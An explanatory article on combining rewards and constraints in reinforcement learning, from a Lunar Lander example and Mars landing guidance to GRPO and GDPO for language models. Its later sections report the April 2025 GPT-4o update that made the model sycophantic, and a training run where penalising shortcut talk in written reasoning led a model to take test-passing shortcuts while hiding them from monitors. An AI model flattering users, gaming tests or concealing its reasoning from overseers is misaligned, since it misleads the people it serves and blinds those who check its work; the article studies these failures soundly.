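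A limit on average fuel use also doesn't keep every flight within the tank's capacity. Under the even mix, half the flights use 100 frames of fuel. If the tank holds only 90, the team would have to limit the probability that a flight needs more than that. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for limiting either an average value or the probability of an event, at one moment or over a whole episode.

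Another problem is that discounting costs understates fuel use. At γ = 0.99, a 60-frame burn that starts 100 frames into the flight counts as only about 17 frames.

### Why the multiplier swings

The calculation above assumes that the agent switches policies at once. Suppose instead that it needs five more rounds of training after the other policy becomes better, and that η is 0.001, so λ moves by 0.02 a round.

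| Round | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The careful policy flies, 20 frames over budget |
| 10 | 0.20 | The two policies tie, but the agent still flies the careful one |
| 15 | 0.30 | The agent switches to the tight policy |
| 20 | 0.20 | The policies tie again, but the agent still flies the tight one |
| 25 | 0.10 | The agent switches back to the careful policy |

From then on, λ swings between 0.1 and 0.3. The averages over a full cycle are correct, at 80 frames and 3 per cent crashes. But training always ends with either a lander that is over budget or one that crashes in 5 per cent of attempts. The team could save a policy from each half of the cycle and choose between them at random, with equal probability, before each attempt.

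*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings using control engineering. The standard update is integral control, in which the multiplier is a running total of past constraint violations. It therefore keeps rising until the violations stop, however fast the policy is improving. To damp the swings, the paper adds one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to its rate of change.

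*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as widely recognised even with a single multiplier, and finds that learning a separate multiplier for each state makes it worse. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the instability with a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but tests it only in simulation.

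Calculating the multiplier exactly at each round wouldn't help, because L is linear in λ for a fixed policy. The harshest multiplier is therefore the largest one allowed if the policy is over the limit, and zero if it is under. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method avoids it and met its average cost budget in all six test settings.

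Noise adds to the difficulty, especially for rare events. Suppose the limit on crashes is 1 per cent and the policy crashes in 3 per cent of attempts. The policy still has about a 22 per cent chance of landing fifty times without a crash, and the multiplier would then fall when it should rise. Average fuel use is much easier to estimate from fifty flights.

### Limits that cannot be met

Suppose the team cuts the budget to 50 frames, fewer than even the tight policy needs. A policy that never fires the engine still meets the budget, but it crashes every time, for a return of −100. The multiplier rises to about 3.2, where this policy ties with the tight one. The best mixture then uses the tight policy five times in six and the no-engine policy the rest of the time. It meets the budget exactly and crashes in 21 per cent of attempts.

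The obvious repair is to add a second limit, such as at most 5 per cent crashes. However, none of these policies, mixed or not, can meet both limits, so at least one multiplier would keep growing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means its limit cannot be met, which makes it a useful warning. A fixed penalty would produce some compromise without this warning, and the team might never find out that its requirements were incompatible.

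### Whether limits are easier to set than weights

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for requirements that a team can't give up, partly because stated limits make the team more accountable. Anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

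Ramirez and colleagues also compare how hard penalised and constrained methods are to tune. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84 per cent accurate at the target, compared with 74 per cent for the closest penalty weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each extra weight requires another training run. In another experiment, which removed half of a neural network's connections, it took seven runs to find an acceptable penalty, while a constrained method needs one.

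These supervised-learning problems use a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning is probably harder, because the agent's data change with its policy. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement-learning library, warns that results depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value and step size. If either is too large, the agent earns little reward, and if either is too small, the agent may break the limit.

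Two robotics studies from 2025 had mixed results. In one, Ishihara and colleagues at Sony trained Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up from arbitrary poses. They used only limits on the final pose, falls, body contact with the floor, leg joint speed and final tilt, with no reward. The multipliers on these limits served as the weights. In simulation, the trained policy brought the robot to its upright pose, while policies trained on five hand-written rewards did not. The policy then worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses tested.

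The hand-written rewards were a fairly weak baseline, with only a pose term and a penalty for falling, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work. PPO with multipliers failed on the same task, so the training algorithm mattered as well as the constraints. The final policy also violated the limit that the robot's body should never touch the floor, with a measured contact rate of 0.6 per cent.

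Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, obtained a less favourable result for multipliers. They trained a simulated 60-kilogram, four-legged robot to walk fast without leaning more than 0.2 radians, and counted violations both during and after training. They chose each method's settings by grid search.

With a well-chosen fixed penalty, the robot broke the limit three times in 25,000 steps and reached about 0.3 metres per second. With the multiplier method, it leaned by up to about 20 degrees, with an estimated violation probability of 0.02. One likely reason is that the multiplier starts near zero, so the robot has to break the limit for a while before the penalty is large enough to stop it.

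Their own method, ROGER, recalculates the weights at every step from how close the robot is to its limits:

weight on speed = 1 − the sum of (estimated lean / limit)², but never below 0

The penalties share the remaining weight. If the robot is halfway to its sideways limit and otherwise level, speed has a weight of 0.75, which falls to zero at the limit. ROGER broke the limit once in 50,000 steps and reached 0.6 metres per second. The paper describes this as 50 per cent faster than with the fixed penalty, though by its rounded figures it is twice as fast. A real robot then learned to walk in about an hour without falling in any of five trials.

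A lander that trains in simulation can crash without damage, so the multiplier's slow start matters much less. ROGER's theory also assumes that the best policy incurs almost no penalty. That suits a penalty on leaning but not one on fuel, since every safe landing burns some. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested a hopping robot that breaks this assumption. With ROGER, it travelled 20 per cent further and used 57 per cent less torque than with the default reward, but the method could no longer rule out falls.

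### The two-step Mars landing

Planetary landing has a well-developed method based on strict priority. Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf, in *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization* (2010), plan the final descent of a Mars lander after it drops its parachute, when wind may have carried it far from its target. Their program does two calculations:

1. Find the smallest landing error, D, that the craft can achieve with the fuel on board.
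2. Among the trajectories that land within D of the target, find the one that uses the least fuel.

Whether the goal is precision or fuel efficiency, the craft must land safely, reaching the ground with zero velocity and staying within its thrust limits. Precision takes priority over fuel. The usual alternative is a weighted sum of distance and fuel, but Blackmore and colleagues objected that people generally choose the weights "in an ad hoc manner" and that the result may make no physical sense.

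In their first simulated case, the craft starts 1.5 kilometres up and about 2 kilometres to the side, with 400 kg of usable fuel. It reaches the target using 399.4 kg. The second case adds 40 metres per second of sideways speed away from the target. Reaching the target would now take at least 414 kg, so the program lands the craft safely 404 metres short, using all 400 kg.

This is practical on board because the problem can be reformulated as a convex one, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall. Solvers for convex problems finish within a known number of iterations. The original problem isn't convex because the engine, once lit, can't throttle below a minimum. Full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both allowed, but their average, zero thrust, is not.

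Blackmore and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a second quantity, which determines fuel use and must stay between the engine's limits. The actual thrust can be anything up to that quantity. In a plan that minimises fuel, the two are equal because any excess would burn fuel without producing thrust, so the engine can carry out the plan. They prove this for trajectories that touch the edge of the permitted approach cone at most once, a condition that held in all their Mars simulations.

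The proof doesn't cover the first calculation. When the program minimises only the landing error, nothing discourages it from counting fuel as burned for thrust it doesn't use, and the engine may not be able to follow the resulting plan. The second calculation therefore corrects the plan as well as saving fuel. Each of the two example cases took between 14 and 15 seconds on a laptop of the time.

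Rockets have flown with this kind of guidance. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested the G-FOLD program on a small Masten Space Systems rocket in 2013. Blackmore, who had moved to SpaceX, wrote in a 2016 article that the company's landing rockets also solve convex problems on board. These flights are good evidence for the convex calculation. They are weaker evidence for the strict order, because a craft that can reach its target has no landing error left and only has to minimise fuel.

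Iafrate, Brandonisio and colleagues (2025), in *Propulsive landing of launchers’ first stages with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the basic version of the method handles only linear dynamics, that some constraints have no convex form, and that a cone-shaped approach path is unsuitable when steep obstacles are close to the pad. These limits are among their reasons for training a landing policy by reinforcement learning instead.

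### How much fuel a centimetre is worth

If precision ranks strictly above fuel efficiency, the optimizer will use any amount of fuel for any gain in precision, however small. This is often reasonable for Blackmore's Mars lander, since fuel left after touchdown may have no further use, but it could be a serious mistake for a craft that has to take off again. The Mars lander had only 0.6 kg of fuel to spare even in the case where it reached its target.

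The remedy is to add a tolerance. If anything within 10 metres of the best achievable point is good enough, the second calculation can use D + 10 metres in place of D. The designer then has to choose the tolerance as well as rank the objectives.

The same thing happens with crashes. The very cautious policy from earlier fires for 250 frames and crashes in 0.5 per cent of attempts. A strict order that puts safety first prefers it to the careful policy, even though it fires for 150 more frames on every flight to prevent one crash in 200 flights. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the two policies count as equally safe, and the careful policy is preferred because it uses less fuel.

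A weighted sum can imitate a strict order when there are only a few policies. Here, any crash penalty worth more than 30,000 frames makes the very cautious policy score highest. But if policies can use ever more fuel for ever smaller gains in safety, no finite penalty is large enough to imitate the strict order.

Strict orders also break the continuity condition that Bowling and colleagues require for a single reward. Suppose A crashes in 1 per cent of attempts and uses 60 frames, B crashes in 1 per cent and uses 100, and C crashes in 5 per cent and uses 60. With safety first, A is better than B and B is better than C. Continuity requires some weighted coin toss between A and C to be as good as B. But any chance of flying C raises the crash rate above 1 per cent, which makes the toss worse than B, and with no chance of C the toss always gives A, which is better than B.

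### Teaching an agent a priority order

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) applies strict priorities to agents that learn by trial and error. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which compares second letters only when the first letters match. In one version, the agent keeps a separate estimate of future return for each goal. At every step, it discards actions whose estimated return on the top goal is below the best by more than a tolerance, then compares the remaining actions on the next goal.

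Suppose a lander estimates its chance of a safe landing at 98 per cent if it fires the main engine, 97.5 per cent if it fires a side engine and 90 per cent if it does nothing. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, it rules out doing nothing, then picks the side engine because it uses less fuel than the main engine.

But small concessions at each step can add up. The paper shows that the total loss on the top goal is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 1 percentage point guarantees nothing about the chance of landing safely. The paper also proves that the agent follows the strict order exactly if the tolerance is smaller than every gap between two actions' values, but generally nobody can know those gaps in advance.

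Their other version is closer to constrained learning. The agent improves the top goal as far as it can, then improves the next one while a multiplier keeps the top goal near the level already reached. Because the limit is set during training, this is useful when a team wants the safest possible lander but doesn't know how safe a lander can be.

The tests gave uneven results. On a grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward, while two others matched several constrained methods on safety and earned more reward. At a busy simulated road junction, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often, which the paper describes as failing gracefully. This behavior would be less desirable in a lander, because an agent that couldn't learn to avoid crashes would go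 on to save fuel, and it would use the least fuel by never firing the engine.

A related approach ranks the objectives but stops counting an objective once it reaches a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal state. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, but this approach is much less mature than convex guidance.

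### Limits and weights together

A limit gives no credit for doing better than it requires, so the worst acceptable result can become the target. If the team allows 3 per cent crashes and asks for the least fuel, training will use up the whole allowance and produce the even mix of careful and tight landings. The careful policy crashes only a third as often as that mix and uses just 20 more frames. Ishihara and colleagues mention the opposite difficulty, that a task such as walking as fast as possible has no natural limit and so still needs a reward.

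The team can keep the limit and also penalise crashes in the reward. At 5,000 frames per crash, the careful policy has a total penalty of 100 + 50 = 150 frames per flight, and the tight one has 60 + 250 = 310. Training now produces the careful policy, which crashes in 1 per cent of attempts, so the multiplier on the 3 per cent limit falls to zero. If the fuel penalty later proves too high, or a harder landing site makes crashes more likely, the multiplier can rise again in training.

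## Several rewards in the training of language models

Companies that train language models face the same problem as the designers of the lander's reward, but with more goals. An answer should be correct, follow the required format, stay reasonably short, do no harm and satisfy the person who asked. The model is the policy, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the answer. Most rewards come only when the answer is complete, like the ±100 on Lunar Lander's last frame. A program scores the finished answer on each goal, combines the scores and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

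### How GRPO compares answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a popular way to make this adjustment. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. The program scores each answer on every goal and adds the scores to get a total.
3. It converts each total into an advantage, which measures how the answer compares with the rest of its group.
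4. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula in the third step is

advantage = (total − group average) / group standard deviation

PPO normally uses a second network to predict the return. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, much like flying a lander several times from the same start and comparing the flights.

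Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. Each answer earns 1 point if it is correct and 1 point if it stays within a length limit.

| Answer | Correct | Within the limit | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.22 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |

If correctness and brevity each have a weight of 1, a long correct answer earns the same reward as a short wrong one, which few people would want.

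### When totals of 1 and 2 give the same signal

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. In a group of two answers, where one meets neither goal and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same and the answer gets no extra credit for meeting the second goal.

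The problem arises between groups. Within a single group, GRPO still ranks an answer that meets both goals above an answer that meets only one, as with A and B in the table.

Their remedy, also called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

combined advantage = w₁ × (normalised reward 1) + w₂ × (normalised reward 2) + …

The totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then normalises the combined advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

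In another example from Liu and colleagues, GDPO with equal weights does not preserve the difference they expect. Three answers each meet exactly one of two goals, so all the totals are 1 and GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO's advantages are also zero, because whenever one reward is 1 the other is 0, so their normalised values are exact opposites and cancel when added.

Some ties are also what the designer intended. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that adding rewards before normalising hides all differences between answers with the same total. If the designer chose the weights carefully to reflect how much each reward is worth relative to the others, those answers are equally good and should tie.

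### What separate normalisation does to the exchange rates

As Munn and colleagues warned, normalising each term separately removes the terms' relative scale. For example, one lander flight might fire its engine for 150 frames and land, while another fires for 100 frames and crashes. If landing earns 100, crashing earns −100 and each frame of firing subtracts 0.3, the totals are 55 and −130, so GRPO gives the landing the higher advantage. If the program instead normalises the landing and fuel rewards separately, the successful flight gets +0.71 for landing and −0.71 for fuel, and the crashed flight gets the reverse. With equal weights on the normalised rewards, both flights have a combined advantage of zero, even if the crashed flight used only one frame less fuel.

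The weights still have an effect under GDPO, but they no longer fix how much one reward counts relative to another. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. If eight of 16 answers are correct and 15 are within the length limit, the standard deviations are about 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length. With both weights set to 1, being correct raises an answer's combined advantage by 1.9 and being within the limit raises it by 4, so length counts about twice as much as correctness on this prompt. The distortion is small for yes-or-no rewards in groups of four, where any nonzero standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58.

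Whether this is a fault depends on where the original scales came from. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which had already proposed reweighting rewards by their variance, lists not having to tune the scales by hand as an advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GDPO when rewards have very different scales or variances, because GRPO lets the most variable reward dominate. That advice is sound when the scales are arbitrary, but a team that had set them to reflect how much fuel avoiding a crash is worth would lose that information.

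### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. For tool use, a model had to call the right software functions with the right inputs and write its output in a required format. For mathematics, it earned rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. For code, it earned rewards for passing tests, staying within the limit and running without errors. The table shows one model and one benchmark for each task.

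| Task and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME mathematics: over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| CodeContests: tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| CodeContests: over the limit | 83.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| CodeContests: code with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

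GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures, but with a larger model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics benchmarks. The length limit also held back accuracy on AIME. GRPO made the model much more concise but lowered its accuracy by nearly seven percentage points, and with GDPO, accuracy was only about the same as before training.

Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, which keeps GRPO's subtraction but omits the division. Totals of 0 and 2 then give a signal twice as strong as totals of 0 and 1, and the rewards keep their original relative weights. On tool use, the model trained this way never produced the correct format, probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness dominated. If so, part of GDPO's advantage on this task comes from giving format more influence, and a larger format weight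 might have achieved something similar.

### An easy goal beside a hard one

In the mathematics runs, the model learned to write short answers long before its answers improved. Under both methods, the length reward was close to its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell.

Liu and colleagues tried the obvious response, lowering the weight on length, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. A small weight is enough to secure a goal that is easy to meet. This resembles the careful lander, which remained the best policy when the fuel penalty doubled from 0.05 to 0.1.

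GRPO can also cancel a reward's weight entirely. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the total rewards differ only in the length term, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels that term's weight. The short wrong answers get the same positive advantage whether the weight is 1 or 0.01.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward so that a short answer earned the length point only if it was also correct. With this change, the answers in a group all get the same reward if they are all wrong, so the model learns nothing from that group.

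| Results on AIME problems, 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this change, GDPO produced a model that was more accurate and far more concise than the original. The weights also became more useful, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily raised the share of overlong answers. The reward has the same form as the lander bonus that rewards leftover fuel only after a safe landing.

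Which goal is easier varies from task to task. In an experiment in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off quickly while format was still improving. *SAW* therefore adjusts the weights during training. This may work better than fixed weights, but it means no single set of weights describes what the finished model was trained to do.

### Rewards that rise and fall together

Conditioning one reward on another, such as giving the length point only to correct answers, tends to make the two rise and fall together, and adding them then counts their shared part twice.

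Olaleye and colleagues give a formula for the effect. When rewards are normalised, the combined signal follows each reward with a strength equal to that reward's own weight plus every other reward's weight multiplied by its correlation with that reward. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.3 and their correlation is 0.5. The combined signal follows correctness with a strength of 1 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 1.15 and format with a strength of 0.3 + (1 × 0.5) = 0.8. Format was meant to count for 30 per cent as much as correctness, but by this measure it counts for about 70 per cent. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't necessarily an error, because correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant to set how much one unit of each raw reward counts.

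The WAS-PO method removes the overlap between rewards before adding them. On tool use, its training reward was almost 4 per cent higher than GDPO's with three or four rewards, but its accuracy on new problems was no better with three and 0.03 lower with four. With two rewards, even its training reward was lower.

The correction can also turn a weight negative, so that training penalises the behaviour it was supposed to encourage. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens at any correlation above 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the two rewards were almost identical, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also adjusts for correlation and can run on top of GDPO, but it does not claim that the combination is always better. So far, GDPO looks like a useful default with known distortions, and these two alternatives don't clearly improve on it.

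### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Safety fits poorly into a sum of rewards, for the same reason that a lander's crash rate does. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, gives an example using GDPO. When safety is one of five normalised rewards, an attempt that scores 8 on its goal but breaks a safety rule can have a higher advantage than a safe attempt that scores 5.

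In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that uses separate models for helpfulness and harm. People judge pairs of answers separately on each, so they don't have to decide how much harm a helpful answer excuses. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness judgments and a cost model learns to predict the harm judgments. Training then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost, with a Lagrange multiplier adjusting the balance between them.

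A limit on the average has the weakness described earlier for fuel budgets. Suppose a harmful answer has a harm score of 5, a harmless one has a score of −1 and the average may not exceed 0. A model could give one harmful answer in every six and still meet the limit.

Liu and colleagues mention other researchers' methods for separating the goals. One trains a different model for each preference and merges the models when they are used, and another, ALARM, arranges the rewards in a hierarchy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also argues for combining policies, because GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly and conflicting goals can still pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. Even so, Liu and colleagues describe adding all the rewards and applying GRPO as the usual approach.

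### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers.

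OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a new term can do this without changing the old one. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0 and 1. Under the primary reward alone, the frank answer scores 0.4 higher. If the ratings are added with a weight above 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher.

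Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The small share of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results and user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

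The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model that had learned to collect approval would therefore do well. Judging a lander by its training return has the same weakness.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained, in a statement reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the measured results look good.

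This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes. Doing so would require training the model again without the new reward.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. By reading it, developers can often detect shortcuts, such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning.

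According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by roughly 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46.

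The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Writing about them less evidently sacrificed less reward, since the model still earned the full reward for a passing solution. A robot that crouches to save energy likewise avoids a penalty in the way that sacrifices the least reward, but anyone can see it crouching. In the language model's case, the penalty also removed the evidence that developers would have used to notice the problem.

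In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which gives some support for this explanation. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. The comparison also concerns what the model wrote, and doesn't establish that the penalty caused the 26 per cent rise in shortcuts.

### Rewards that are learned

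Some rewards for language models are harder to measure than those in Lunar Lander. The game's code reads the craft's exact position and counts every frame of engine fire, so its terms measure what they are supposed to measure, even if the weights are wrong. A program can count an answer's tokens just as reliably, and it can compare a maths answer with the known solution. But nobody has a formula for whether an answer is helpful or harmless. Those scores usually come from another model trained on people's judgments, and they can be wrong in ways that no choice of weights corrects.

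The units of the scores are also uncertain. Reward models generally learn from comparisons between two answers, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, only the order of their scores is trustworthy. A gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference in quality for one kind of answer and none for another. A designer can set the penalty for a crash equal to that for 5,000 frames of fuel because both quantities mean the same thing on every flight, but there is no comparable way to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

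GOPO, one method the guide describes, therefore discards the scores and uses only each answer's rank within its group. This removes meaningless gaps between scores but also real ones, so an answer gets the same credit whether it is barely better than the next one or far better. It also can't help when the order is wrong, as when users prefer the flattering answer.

Learned rewards are also harder to check before training. For the lander, a few lines of arithmetic gave the fuel penalty at which falling scores higher than landing, but a reward model has no short formula to solve this way. A team can still use the reward model to score some hand-written answers, including flattering and evasive ones, and check that the good answers score highest.
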